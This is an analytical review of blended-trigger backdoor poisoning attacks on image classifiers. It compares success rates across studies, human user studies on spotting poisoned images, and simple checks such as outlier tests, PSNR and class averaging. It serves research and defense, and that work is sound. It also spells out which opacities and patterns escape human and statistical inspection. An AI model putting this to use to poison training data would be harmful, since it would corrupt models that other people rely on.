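Success rates in earlier comparisons were often much lower. In 2020, Truong and colleagues tested two triggers that cover the whole image. One was a wave of lighter and darker stripes at an opacity of 0.1. The other was a *low-variance* pattern at an opacity of 0.5, built from combinations of pixels that vary little across the training images. They chose the highest opacities at which the change was not yet completely apparent.

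They used three networks with weights already trained on ImageNet, and two datasets: CIFAR-10 and a collection of about 4,200 flower photographs at 224×224 pixels. The success rates, in percent, are averages over all possible target classes:

| Network | Stripes, CIFAR-10 | Stripes, flowers | Low-variance, CIFAR-10 | Low-variance, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 90 | 24 | 55 | 26 |
| NasNet | 63 | 18 | 6 | 6 |
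| NasNet-Mobile | 79 | 14 | 16 | 12 |

The low-variance pattern did worse than the stripes in most tests, although the statistical theory discussed earlier predicts that triggers work best in directions where clean images hardly vary. That theory describes what a good learner can do with enough data, but these networks had only roughly 300 poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and fewer than 100 on the flowers. The small number of examples probably also explains why the stripes worked much less well on the flowers than on CIFAR-10, even though the flower images were larger.

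The choice of images to poison also mattered. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet50, the stripes succeeded on 97% of test images when the poisoned training images came from all the other classes, but on only 58% when they came from a single class. Truong and colleagues suggest that a network learns the trigger better when many kinds of image with the same pattern share one label. A network that has seen the pattern only on cats could also learn to label cats with the stripes as trucks, without doing the same for ships.

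They also found that training the poisoned models further on a clean set about a quarter the size of the original greatly weakened the backdoors. Neither whole-image trigger then succeeded on more than 8% of images on average, though the backdoor sometimes survived at sufficiently high opacities.

Wu and colleagues' BackdoorBench later gave researchers a standard version of the blended attack. In Tajalli and colleagues' study, Blend succeeded on 94.8% of CIFAR-10 images with 150 poisoned examples, about half as many as Truong and colleagues used in 2020. More poison alone therefore does not explain the higher success rates. Tajalli and colleagues used a stronger trigger and a different network, and they trained for 200 epochs, whereas Truong and colleagues stopped after 15 to 27 on average. Any of these differences could have raised the success rate, but the studies differ in too many ways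 to tell which mattered most.

### Compression, blur, noise and printing

The results so far come from triggered images that reach the model unchanged. In practice, a website may compress an image, or a camera may photograph a printed copy. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023, a different group from the one behind the statistical theory) compares eight existing attacks under such conditions with a new one, which uses an image generator to add an ordinary object, such as a red flower, to each photograph. The Blended attack came from BackdoorBench, so its opacity was probably the default of 0.2.

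With 5% of the training images poisoned, the unaltered blended trigger succeeded against a ResNet-18 on 97.29% of images in a collection of dog breeds and 93.48% in a collection of foods, all photographs of 224×224 pixels. When Wang and colleagues printed triggered images and photographed the prints, the success rates fell to 26.19% and 33.33%.

The percentages for the printed dogs are multiples of 1/42 and those for the foods are multiples of 1/30, so the tests probably used only 42 and 30 photographs. With so few, the true rate for the dogs could be between about 15% and 41%, but even 41% is far below the original 97%. The BadNets patch had even lower success rates, 0% and 6.67%, so visibility alone doesn't make a trigger work after printing. The red flower kept a success rate of 97.62%. Training on an object that looks different in each image may help the network recognise it under many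 conditions, while training on one exact pattern does nothing to make the network tolerate changes to it.

Wang and colleagues tested a blended trigger on an object detector, a model that finds and names every object in a picture. The trigger was meant to make the model call every object an aeroplane, and it succeeded on 77.68% of the objects in digital images but on 39.92% after the images were printed. They also tested a model that decides whether two photographs show the same person, blending green glasses into 1% of its training images. The model then mistook other people for the target in 91.30% of the digital tests, 59.17% of the printed tests and 63.31% of the tests in which people wore real green glasses. This supports the finding from the 2017 camera test that a real accessory can trigger a backdoor created with digital images, though less reliably.

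Printing and photographing an image changes its colours, sharpness and alignment together. To separate some of these effects, Wang and colleagues tested models with 10% of their training data poisoned on images damaged by JPEG compression at quality settings from 1 to 30, Gaussian blur with a window of up to 19 pixels, or random noise with a standard deviation of up to 28. They conclude that compression and noise can disable almost all invisible triggers, including Blended. They show the results for individual attacks only as curves, so the exact loss for Blended is not available. Their JPEG settings also compress images much more than the usual settings for photographs, which are often 75 or more.

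By a rough calculation, a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of three pixels leaves only about 9% of a noise pattern's strength, reducing it from 15 levels to 1.4 at an opacity of 0.2. The same blur hardly changes the tint inside a large, evenly coloured part of a cartoon, so the choice of pattern should matter here.

JPEG compression also affects the two patterns unequally. It divides the image into blocks of 8×8 pixels, breaks each block into coarse and fine waves, and rounds the strength of each wave to a multiple of a fixed step. With the standard rounding table at quality 10, the steps are at least 50 units, so a wave weaker than 25 disappears unless the photograph adds to it. Noise at an opacity of 0.2 adds about 15 units to a typical wave. A cartoon that tints a whole block by 20 levels adds 160 units to the value that stores the block's average brightness, where the step is 80,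 so the tint survives. The Hello Kitty pattern should therefore withstand blur and strong compression much better than noise of the same opacity.

Random noise added to the finished image should remove less information about the pattern than either. For the idealised detector described earlier, noise with a standard deviation of 28 levels weakens the signal by less than 10%. If such noise disables a trained model's backdoor, the pattern is still in the image, but the model has probably learned to respond to a more fragile part of it.

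Data augmentation applies changes such as random shifts, flips and crops to images during training. Random shifts may make a noise pattern harder to learn, but they may also make the finished backdoor less sensitive to small shifts. None of these studies compares the same blended attack with and without augmentation. The closest test used Manifold Mixup, a training method that averages the network's internal representations of two images and their labels. Truong and colleagues found that it did not weaken a backdoor on average, whereas another training method lowered the success rate from 82% to 51%. Their trigger was an opaque black square, so the results could differ for a faint pattern over the whole image.

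An attacker who expects some damage to the image may be able to compensate by making the trigger more opaque at test time. In the 2017 and 2025 opacity experiments, this usually raised the success rate, but the images were undamaged.

### Comparing success rates between studies

Researchers don't all count successes in the same way. Some include images of the target class, which raises the result. For a model that still recognises its clean target images in a ten-class dataset, the reported rate is then roughly

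$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{all}} \approx 0.9 \times \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{others}} + 0.1$$

where $\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{others}}$ is the success rate on the other nine classes. Blend's 73.5% on Imagenette would become 76%. With 100 classes, the difference is at most one percentage point.

A study's results often show whether it counted test images from the target class. Tajalli and colleagues must have left them out on Imagenette, because they report rates as low as 0.565% for failed attacks. Wang and colleagues probably left them out for the eight existing attacks in their dog-breed test, because those success rates are all multiples of 1/700 and 50 of the 750 test images are in the target class. Lin and colleagues probably counted them on CIFAR-10. If so, leaving them out would lower the 46.1% success rate for a Hello Kitty trigger at an opacity of 0.05 to about 40%.

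Stricter definitions, such as the 2017 study's confidence threshold, can also lower a success rate. The stated poisoning rate may need converting too. The 10% in Truong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments is a share of the target class, or about 1% of the training set.

Opacity and pattern affect the success rate more than any of these counting rules. In the 2025 experiments, raising only the test opacity could turn a failed attack into a nearly perfect one, and success rates for the three patterns on CLIP differed by almost 14 points.

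A high success rate can also be misleading if the model classifies clean images poorly. WaNet succeeded on 76.19% of the printed dog photographs, the second-best result in that test, but the same model recognised only 33.33% of the clean prints. Such a model may assign many images to the target class whether or not they carry the trigger, so its success rate is weak evidence for the backdoor. To check for this, a study can report how often the model gives the target label to clean images of other classes under the same conditions.

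Small differences between success rates near 100% are not very informative. Blend's rates of 99.8% on CIFAR-10 and 99.7% on CIFAR-100 differ by less than two training runs of the same attack might. Success rates vary more between attacks at the lower poisoning rate, but a single run is also less reliable there, especially on Imagenette, where the result depends on which 28 or so images the attacker happened to poison.

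## What people notice in blended images

A blended attack fails if someone looks through the training images and removes the poisoned ones. When researchers warned people about the attack and showed them blended traffic signs, the viewers missed only 1.4% of the tampered ones. A curator who doesn't expect an attack would probably miss more, and in a collection of 600,000 photographs may never look at a poisoned image.

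### Why faint patterns are easy to miss

An overlay becomes visible when it makes neighbouring parts of a picture differ enough in brightness. Vision researchers measure this difference as contrast, $(L_1 - L_2)/(L_1 + L_2)$, where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the two brightnesses. The smallest contrast a person can detect, called the *contrast threshold*, is about 1% or slightly less for stripes of medium width on a plain screen.

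Suppose an attacker blends a cartoon with black outlines on white into a photograph of a mid-grey wall, at an opacity of 0.02, the lowest that Chen and colleagues used in training. The wall's pixel value of 128 becomes 125 under the outlines and 131 elsewhere. A screen's light output rises roughly with the pixel value to the power 2.2, so the contrast is about 5%, and someone looking for the cartoon could probably see it.

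Detail in a photograph makes a pattern with detail of similar size and direction harder to see, an effect called *masking*. Hair or foliage can hide fine speckle that would show up on a smooth cheek or a clear sky. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hide and Seek*, found signs of masking when they asked students to look for tampered images. The students missed noise more often in busy photographs, but they noticed most attacks against a plain background, whatever the type of change.

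Random noise at an opacity of 0.2 shifts a typical pixel value by about 15 levels, which would be visible as grain on a blank wall. But much of this noise is only a pixel or two wide, which makes it harder to see. At 60 cm from an ordinary monitor, the finest pixel pattern has about 20 cycles per degree of visual angle, while the eye is most sensitive at roughly 3 to 5. Enlarging the image four times brings the grain into that range. If the noise differs between a pixel's red, green and blue values, some of it is fine colour variation, which people see less sharply than fine variation in brightness.

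A viewer who sees the grain may not realise that it is a trigger, because speckle could also come from poor light or a cheap camera. A cartoon cat across someone's face has no such innocent explanation, and it is easier to recognise because people readily join pieces of edge into an outline and can identify a familiar figure from a few of them. Fields of noise also look much alike, so a curator could go through twenty poisoned photographs without noticing that they all have the same speckle, but would find it hard to dismiss a faint cat that appeared in all twenty.

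### What Chen and colleagues saw

Chen and colleagues judged from two example faces that at an opacity of 0.2, the Hello Kitty pattern looks like a watermark, while the noise pattern is hard to notice. They also considered the translucent glasses inconspicuous at that opacity.

They report no user study. They knew which pattern each image contained, so they were more likely to see it than an unsuspecting curator. But they also wanted to show that the attack was stealthy, and others might have noticed the noise more easily, especially on an enlarged image. Their observation is good evidence that the cartoon is visible at 0.2 but weak evidence that the noise is invisible.

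Later authors have often ignored this difference. Wang and colleagues, who tested how triggers survive printing, list Blended among the attacks whose triggers are not visible. In the same table, they call its trigger semantic, meaning that it shows something recognisable.

### Forty people and fifty traffic signs

The most direct test of a blended trigger is in *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021), the paper that introduced the warping attack. Nguyen and Tran randomly selected 25 images of German traffic signs. For each of five attacks, they made a tampered copy of every image, mixed the 25 copies with the 25 originals, and asked 40 people whether each image was genuine. They had first explained to the participants how the attack worked and what its images looked like.

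The *fooling rate* is the share of wrong answers. With 2,000 answers per attack, half of them about tampered signs, the rates in percent were:

| Attack | Tampered signs | Clean signs | All signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque patch | 8.7 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| Blended | 1.4 | 10.1 | 5.7 |
| SIG (faint stripes) | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Refool (reflections) | 2.3 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| WaNet (warping) | 38.6 | 17.4 | 28.0 |

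The blended attack had the lowest fooling rate on tampered signs. Out of about 1,000 answers, 14 mistook a blended sign for a genuine one, compared with 87 for the patch. Its overall rate of 5.7% consists mostly of false alarms, in which people called a genuine sign tampered. Having learned to expect a faint overlay, they may have started to see one in signs that were merely dirty or badly lit.

Nguyen and Tran argue that a well-hidden trigger also causes more errors on clean images, because people become unsure of what they are looking for. This fits their own attack, but not Blended or Refool, which caused many false alarms although people almost always spotted the tampered signs. Signal detection theory offers a way to separate visibility from a readiness to accuse. If $H$ is the share of tampered images that people flag and $F$ the share of clean ones, then

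$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The result measures how far apart the two kinds of image appear to the viewer, like the signal strength of the idealised detector discussed earlier. A value of 0 means pure guessing. By this measure, Blended scores 3.5, the opaque patch 2.9 and WaNet 1.2. The participants could therefore tell blended signs from clean ones more reliably than signs with a visible patch in one place.

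Nguyen and Tran do not give the blended trigger's opacity, so the 1.4% may not apply to fainter versions. The test also made detection easier, because each tampered sign had its original in the same set and participants saw the same trigger on half of the images. Traffic signs also have large areas of a single colour, which do little to mask an overlay.

### Thirty thousand judgements

Liu and colleagues carried out a larger study because researchers often claimed that their attacks were stealthy but rarely tested this claim. They implemented 20 attacks in 23 versions on six image datasets. Ten of the attacks plant backdoors, and the other ten make small changes that mislead an ordinary model. They sent questionnaires to computer science students at three institutions and received 1,526 responses with 30,369 judgements. Each questionnaire contained 20 images or pairs of images, and each student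 had one of three kinds of help.

| What the student could compare with | Responses | Tampered images flagged | Clean images flagged | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original of each image | 504 | 75.9% | 5.2% | 2.3 |
| Three clean images from the same dataset | 512 | 62.2% | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| Nothing | 510 | 67.9% | 23.7% | 1.2 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the two averages. Students with no clean examples flagged more tampered images than those with three, but they also flagged almost twice as many clean images, and their $d'$ was lower. Liu and colleagues conclude from the tampered images flagged that people who don't know a dataset are not easier to fool, but these students seem to have been more suspicious rather than better at recognising tampering.

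A side-by-side comparison can exaggerate how suspicious an image looks. When Liu and colleagues applied an Instagram colour filter, students noticed the difference from the original in 98.6% of cases. Without the original, only 33% to 39% found the filtered image suspicious. Wang and colleagues note that nobody compares a poisoned image directly with its clean version in a real attack. A visible trigger can therefore go unchallenged if it seems to belong in the picture. Grain or a pair of glasses might seem to belong, but a translucent cartoon cat probably wouldn't.

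Liu and colleagues used a Hello Kitty image as the trigger in their blended attack. They don't state its opacity, but it changed pixel values by 24.5 levels on average. For a cartoon on a white background, this suggests an opacity of roughly 0.18, close to the benchmark value of 0.2.

Liu and colleagues show Blended's detection rates in a bar chart but don't give the numbers. They report that students missed Blended and WaNet more often in ImageNet photographs than in small images, and suggest that each pixel changes less in a larger image. This can't explain the result for Blended, because at a fixed opacity the change per pixel doesn't depend on the image's size. ImageNet photographs are busier, which helps to mask an overlay. The questionnaire also showed these photographs at 200×200 pixels but enlarged the small images to four times their original size.

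### Was the noise really hard to notice?

The students' results cast doubt on Chen and colleagues' view that noise blended at an opacity of 0.2 is hard to notice. Liu and colleagues tested three backdoor attacks that add faint noise-like changes to the whole image. These attacks changed pixel values by 5 to 10 levels on average, and students noticed the changes 70% to 80% of the time. The study did not test blended noise, but noise blended at 0.2 changes pixel values more, by about 13 levels on average.

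Liu and colleagues conclude that people will notice an average change of 5 to 8 levels. Blended noise reaches 5 levels at an opacity of about 0.08, and Chen and colleagues trained with noise at higher opacities, 0.1 and 0.2. The comparison is not exact, because an algorithm computed the noise in the three attacks, giving it a different texture from random noise. The students were also looking for tampering, often in enlarged images.

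The cartoon is more likely to escape notice at an opacity of 0.02, where it changes a typical pixel in white areas by about 3 levels and no pixel by more than 5. At 0.05, the change in white areas is almost 7 levels. In the student study, one attack changed pixel values by only about 1 level on average, but students still reported a difference in 23% of side-by-side comparisons, against 5% for identical pairs. The cartoon at 0.02 may well be invisible in most photographs, but neither Nguyen and Tran nor Liu and colleagues report a result for it.

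### How the task sets the chance level

Fooling rates from different studies are comparable only if guessing would give the same rate in each. In the traffic-sign test, someone who answered at random would be wrong half the time. Someone who called every sign tampered would also be wrong half the time, but the fooling rate on tampered signs would be 0%.

Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a different task in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*. They briefed 20 people on typical triggers, then asked them to pick the poisoned image from groups of five, with 200 groups from each of three datasets. Their attack targets classifiers whose owners add computer-generated images to a small training set. It hides the trigger by altering the image generator's internal data instead of adding a pattern to the finished pixels.

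Someone guessing which of five images is poisoned would be wrong 80% of the time. The participants were wrong 80.22% of the time on average, so they did no better than chance. This is stronger evidence of an invisible trigger than WaNet's 28% fooling rate, but the gap between the two rates exaggerates how much better the new trigger hides. If participants had the same sensitivity ($d'$) as in the traffic-sign test, the fooling rate in the five-image task would be about 43% for WaNet and about 2% for Blended.

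Xiang and colleagues' result also depends on the kind of image. They point out that the small flaws common in computer-generated pictures make a trigger harder to identify. These flaws might also help hide a blended trigger, although a cartoon outline would still look out of place.

### A curator who expects nothing

Participants in all these studies knew they were looking for tampered images, and in the traffic-sign test, half of the images were tampered. Someone preparing a dataset usually checks whether pictures are sharp and correctly labelled, and may never have heard of a blended attack. In visual search experiments, such as simulated baggage checks, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The low fooling rates for Blended therefore show that people can see the trigger, but a curator would probably report it less often than the participants did.

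Whether people notice a trigger also depends on how carefully they look. Liu and colleagues first recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. They collected 200 questionnaires at 50 cents each, but gave up on the platform because the answers were almost random. Participants called pictures different about half the time, whether the pictures were identical or completely different. If a company hired equally careless workers to check its training images, even an obvious watermark could get through.

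A curator may also have an advantage over the participants, because one suspicious image can prompt a wider search. A curator who finds Hello Kitty in one photograph can look for her in the others, but one who finds grain has much less to search for.

In a large dataset, however, the curator may never come across a poisoned image. Suppose a dataset of $N$ images contains $m$ poisoned ones and an inspector checks $n$ images drawn at random. The probability of seeing at least one poisoned image is

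$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-m}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}} \approx 1 - \Big(1 - \frac{m}{N}\Big)^n$$

where the fraction is the chance that all $n$ images are clean. With Chen and colleagues' smallest set of whole-image blends on DeepID, $N$ is about 600,000 and $m$ is 115. For an audit of 1,000 images, this gives

$$P \approx 1 - (1 - 0.000192)^{1000} \approx 0.17$$

The audit has a 17% chance of including at least one poisoned image. If the inspector recognises only half of the poisoned images they see, the chance of catching at least one falls to about 9%.

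The students with three reference images typically needed about 3.3 seconds per image. At that speed, auditing 1,000 images would take 55 minutes. An auditor who wanted a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned image would have to check about 15,400 images, which would take 14 hours. Checking the whole collection would take about 550 hours.

Inspectors also flag clean images by mistake. At the students' false alarm rate of 12.5%, the inspector would flag about 125 clean images in a sample of 1,000, which contains only 0.2 poisoned images on average. The rate was below 5.5% for clear, high-resolution photographs, but that could still mean up to 55 false alarms. After following up dozens of these, an inspector may not look closely at the next image.

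The chance that an audit includes a poisoned image depends heavily on how many there are. With 1,154 poisoned images, an audit of 1,000 images has an 85% chance of including at least one. With the 11 noise images that were enough to attack the pretrained VGG-Face model, the chance is only 2%. The audit works much better on the benchmark datasets. If 0.3% of CIFAR-10 is poisoned, a sample of 1,000 contains three poisoned images on average and has a 95% chance of containing at least one.

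### The wrong label remains

Lowering the opacity hides the trigger, but the label is still wrong. The mismatch can even be easier to notice, because the original photograph is easier to recognise. The user studies asked people to judge only the picture, so they didn't test whether people notice this mismatch. Liu and colleagues note that conventional poisoning attacks don't depend on their training images passing inspection, because the labels are visibly wrong.

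A wrong label on a face becomes obvious mainly when someone compares pictures. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the attacker labels photographs of Kevin Satterfield as Louisa Baileche, and a curator who knows neither person could accept the label. In the blended attack, however, anyone who viewed the target's pictures together as thumbnails would see many different people. Pictures of these other people would make up about a fifth of the images if the target has an average number.

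Ordinary labelling mistakes can make poisoned images less suspicious. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten datasets. At that rate, a collection of 50,000 images would have about 1,650 wrong labels before any attack, and poisoning 0.3% of the images would add only 150 more. A curator who finds a poisoned image might correct its label without suspecting an attack. That image would no longer link the trigger to the wrong label, but the other poisoned images would remain.

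The labeling errors still form an unusual pattern. Accidental ones tend to involve similar classes, such as cats and dogs, while an attacker using a blended trigger usually takes images from every class and gives them all the same label. A curator who reviews the images class by class is therefore more likely to become suspicious than one who sees them in random order.

### Poisoning with correct labels

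Clean-label poisoning removes the clue of a wrong label. But Turner and colleagues, who used an opaque trigger, found that the simple form of this attack mostly fails because the network can recognise the class without the trigger.

Xiang and colleagues assess a trigger by adding it to images of the target class and checking how confidently a clean model still recognises them. The lower the model's confidence, the better the attack should work, because the victim's network is then more likely to rely on the trigger. A faint blend hardly changes the photograph, so a clean model should remain confident. Raising the opacity would make the photograph harder to classify but also the trigger easier to see.

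Xiang and colleagues compared their attack with older ones by poisoning 20% of the target class in six datasets. They tested Refool, which lays a translucent picture over the image as Blended does, but they didn't test Blended itself. Without added generated images, Refool's success rate averaged only 6.0%, the same as a BadNets patch with correct labels. On a small version of CIFAR-10, Refool's rate was 10.3%, about what chance would give with ten classes.

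These figures probably underestimate what such overlays can do. The small CIFAR-10 set had only 100 images per class, so the attacker had 20 poisoned examples. Xiang and colleagues also adjusted the older attacks to keep their triggers invisible. A more visible reflection on a larger dataset might work much better.

SIG shows that a clean-label overlay can succeed with enough poison. In Wang and colleagues' digital tests on a ResNet-18, with 5% of the training images poisoned, it compared with Blended as follows:

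| Dataset | SIG success rate | Blended success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | 83.57% | 97.29% |
| Foods | 95.31% | 93.48% |

If SIG kept the correct labels here, as it normally does, the attacker had to alter 75% of the target breed's images, because the dog dataset has 15 breeds of equal size and the 5% is a share of all the images. An insider who can add only a few dozen photographs could not do this. The stripes are also visible, since people missed them on only 2.7% of the tampered traffic signs.

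Liu and colleagues found that students easily detected clean-label poisoned images, with or without clean examples for comparison. They explain that an attacker who wants the network to learn a strong feature from weak changes ends up making those changes too strong to hide. Correct labels therefore don't make a poisoned image inconspicuous, and may require a more visible trigger.

Xiang and colleagues' own attack avoids much of this trade-off. People couldn't find its poisoned images, which were correctly labelled. Its success rate averaged 71.7%, ranging from 39.9% on a dataset of 196 car types to 98.3% on the small CIFAR-10 set. But the attacker has to control the image generator that produces the extra training data and optimise the trigger against a stand-in for the victim's model.

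## What simple image checks can detect

A person needs hours to look through a few thousand training images, but a program can measure every image in a large collection. Whether it finds the blended images depends on what it measures. The obvious statistical test, which measures how far each image is from the average image, is probably almost useless. A detector that analyses fine detail found at least 96% of the blended images in its developers' main tests, but it worked less well on datasets it had not been trained on.

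### Label counts

All the poisoned images carry the same label, so Chen and colleagues first considered counting the images under each name. They concluded that this doesn't work because the number of images per person in their face collection already varied widely. An extra 115 images of someone who already has about 470 would not stand out when other people have far more.

Counting the images in each class is more useful when every class has a known size. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. If an attacker relabels 2,500 images from the other nine classes, the target class grows to 7,500 and the others shrink to about 4,700. Even with 150 relabelled images, the target class has 5,150, which anyone who knows the dataset could notice. An attacker who publishes a copy of the dataset could bring the target class back to 5,000 by deleting as many of its genuine images as they added.

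### Distance from the average image

Chen and colleagues also tried an outlier test. They averaged all the training images pixel by pixel, measured how far each image was from this average, and removed the farthest 5%, which they considered a large cut for a practical test. None of the removed images were poisoned.

They report this result for two attacks, one using near-copies of a single photograph and one using translucent glasses, but not for whole-image blending. The single-photograph result is weak evidence because the poisoned copies are almost identical, so they pass or fail together, and a photograph picked at random has a 95% chance of passing. The glasses change only part of the face, and only slightly.

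Whole-image blends would probably pass too. If $m$ is the average image, the blending formula gives

$$x' - m = (1-\alpha)(x - m) + \alpha\,(k - m)$$

The photograph's own distance from the average shrinks by the factor $1-\alpha$, and the pattern adds a little distance in another direction. When the photograph and pattern are unrelated, the squared lengths roughly add:

$$\|x' - m\|^2 \approx (1-\alpha)^2\,\|x - m\|^2 + \alpha^2\,\|k - m\|^2$$

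Suppose pixels in a typical photograph differ from the average image by 64 levels and those in a noise pattern by 74. At an opacity of 0.2, the mixture differs from the average by $\sqrt{0.64 \times 64^2 + 0.04 \times 74^2}$, or about 53 levels, which is 17% closer than the original photograph. Blending in a cartoon on a white background instead moves the image about 10% closer. The test therefore tends to remove clean images with strong contrast before blended ones. However, the cartoon's white background can move photographs that are already very bright slightly further from the average.

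Removing the images closest to the average wouldn't help much either. Photographs differ in contrast by far more than 17%, so this check would remove a picture of a ship in fog before most of the poisoned images.

### Scores that compare an image with its original

Researchers often support a claim that a trigger is invisible with scores that compare the altered image with the original. The most common is the *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR), which depends only on the average squared change to the pixels. With pixel values from 0 to 1,

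$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x'_i - x_i)^2, \qquad \mathrm{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

The result is in decibels (dB), and a higher value means a smaller change.

The *structural similarity index* (SSIM) compares the two images in small windows:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x'} + c_1)(2\sigma_{xx'} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_{x'}^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{x'}^2 + c_2)}$$

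Here $\mu$ is a window's average brightness, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, $\sigma_{xx'}$ is the covariance between the two versions, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. A white overlay lowers the brightness part of the formula mainly in dark areas. At an opacity of 0.2, an area with the value 120 brightens to 147, which lowers that part to 0.98, while an area with the value 30 brightens to 75, which lowers it to 0.69.

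*LPIPS* (learned perceptual image patch similarity) measures how much the internal activations of a network trained to recognise objects differ between the two images. Identical images score 0. *Perceptual hashing* (pHash) reduces an image to a short code that describes its coarse structure, so it can match copies of a picture even after resizing or compression. On the scale used here, 100 means the two codes are identical. Because the code leaves out fine detail, blended noise should change it very little.

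Tajalli and colleagues calculated these scores for triggered CIFAR-10 images. The second column shows their total pixel change as an average per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Attack | Average change | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS | pHash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 19.1 | 21.0 | 0.0483 | 89.8 |
| BadNets | 1.1 | 25.8 | 0.0044 | 95.2 |
| WaNet | 3.9 | 31.5 | 0.0043 | 96.1 |
| BppAttack | 2.0 | 40.5 | 0.0002 | 99.2 |

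Blend scores 0.784 on SSIM, compared with 0.956 for BadNets and 0.978 for WaNet. Blend therefore changes the image more than BadNets' visible patch does on all of these measures. Only its largest change to any single pixel is smaller, at 19% of the brightness range compared with 81% for the patch. A paper that reported only this maximum could make Blend look stealthier than BadNets.

The PSNR depends on the opacity in a simple way. Blending changes each pixel by $\alpha(k-x)$, so the average squared change is proportional to $\alpha^2$. Halving $\alpha$ divides it by four and raises the PSNR by

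$$10\,\log_{10} 4 \approx 6.02\ \text{dB}$$

Halving the pattern's opacity should raise the PSNR by about 6 dB. The Hello Kitty pattern scores 21.0 dB at an opacity of 0.2, so it should score about 27 dB at 0.1, 33 dB at 0.05 and 41 dB at 0.02. Measurements of Adaptive Blend are consistent with this rule. Its poisoned images contain about half of the pattern's area, at three quarters of the opacity used in its triggered images, which should raise the PSNR by 2.5 + 3.0 = 5.5 dB. Tajalli and colleagues measured 20.9 dB for the triggered images and 26.4 dB for the poisoned ones, a difference of 5.5 dB.

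By this measure, Blend changes an image less than the patch does when its opacity is below about 0.115, and less than WaNet does when it is below about 0.06. At the faintest opacity Chen and colleagues used in training, Blend would score about as well as BppAttack. Its poor scores in the table therefore come from the opacity the benchmark used, not from blending in general.

PSNR also does not depend on how a change is arranged across the image. For a typical photograph, noise at an opacity of 0.2 should score about 22 dB, only slightly better than the cartoon's 21 dB, although the noise is much harder to notice.

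Other scores can rank triggers differently by how much they change an image. Liu and colleagues compared Blended with a BadNets patch on 24 measures, averaged over six datasets. Blended did worse on 19 of them, including PSNR and SSIM, but it changed images less by LPIPS (0.007, against 0.034 for the patch) and by perceptual hash. The LPIPS order was the reverse on CIFAR-10 in the 2026 study. This may be partly because Liu and colleagues used a larger patch, 4×4 pixels in black and white, and partly because the scores were implemented differently. An LPIPS comparison of Blended with a patch therefore means little without the details of both triggers.

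Liu and colleagues also measured how well the scores matched their students' answers across all the attacks. When students could see the original, the rank correlation between an attack's PSNR and how often they detected it was −0.82, where −1 would be perfect agreement. It weakened to −0.59 when they had only three clean images for reference, and to −0.48 when they had none. The correlation for LPIPS weakened less, from 0.78 to 0.64 and 0.59. Someone without the original has to judge whether an image looks natural, which none of these scores directly measures.

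Someone inspecting a poisoned dataset usually can't calculate the scores, because the attacker has supplied only the altered image. Tajalli and colleagues intend them for researchers who already have the clean data and the trigger, and state that the scores are not detection methods.

If the attacker has altered a public dataset and the inspector has a trusted copy, an exact comparison of the files reveals every changed image, however faint the trigger. This wouldn't expose the attacker in the 2017 experiments, who added new photographs. If those photographs came from the internet, a search by perceptual hash might find the originals, since blending in the trigger changes the hash little. Subtracting an original from its poisoned copy would then leave $\alpha(k-x)$, in which the cartoon trigger would probably be recognisable.

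### Averaging each class

An inspector without the originals can still use the fact that the pattern is the same in every poisoned image. Averaging all the images with one label blurs the photographs together but keeps the pattern in place. If a share $q$ of the class is poisoned, the average image is

$$\bar{x}_{\text{class}} = q\alpha\,k + q(1-\alpha)\,\bar{x}_{\text{poisoned}} + (1-q)\,\bar{x}_{\text{clean}}$$

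where $\bar{x}_{\text{poisoned}}$ is the average of the poisoned photographs before blending and $\bar{x}_{\text{clean}}$ the average of the genuine ones. The pattern keeps a fraction $q\alpha$ of its contrast.

With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the target class has 5,000 genuine images and 2,500 poisoned ones, so the poisoned fraction $q$ is a third. At an opacity of 0.2, the pattern appears in the class's average image at $0.33 \times 0.2$, or about 7%, of its full contrast. With 0.3% poisoned, the class has 150 poisoned images, so $q$ is 150/5,150 and the pattern appears at about 0.6% of its full contrast.

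These fractions are useful only if the pattern is stronger than the variation between photographs that remains after averaging. If each photograph varies by 64 levels around its class average, averaging $n$ images leaves a variation of $64/\sqrt{n}$ levels. The table compares this with the strength of the pattern, measured as the step between black and white for the cartoon and as the standard deviation for noise. All the figures are rough calculations, not published test results.

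| Poisoned data | Contrast kept | Pattern (levels) | Leftover variation (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cartoon at 0.2, 5% poisoned | 6.7% | 17 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10, cartoon at 0.2, 0.3% poisoned | 0.6% | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Faces, 115 images with cartoon at 0.02 | 0.4% | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Faces, 115 images with noise at 0.2 | 3.9% | 2.9 | 2.7 |

In the first case, an inspector who stretched the contrast of the ten class averages would probably see the cartoon in one of them. In the second, the outline is only slightly stronger than the leftover variation. It is also harder to see against the class's real average, a blurred bird or ship with much more contrast than 1.5 levels. Comparing the class average with those of other classes removes what all the photographs have in common, but not what is typical of birds.

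Averaging each person's photographs would probably not reveal the faint cartoon in the face data. The photographs are aligned, so their average is a fairly clear face, and its eyes and mouth would hide a one-level outline. Many of the photographs are also nearly identical because they come from videos, so they cancel out less well than independent pictures would. An inspector would have to compare 1,283 such averages.

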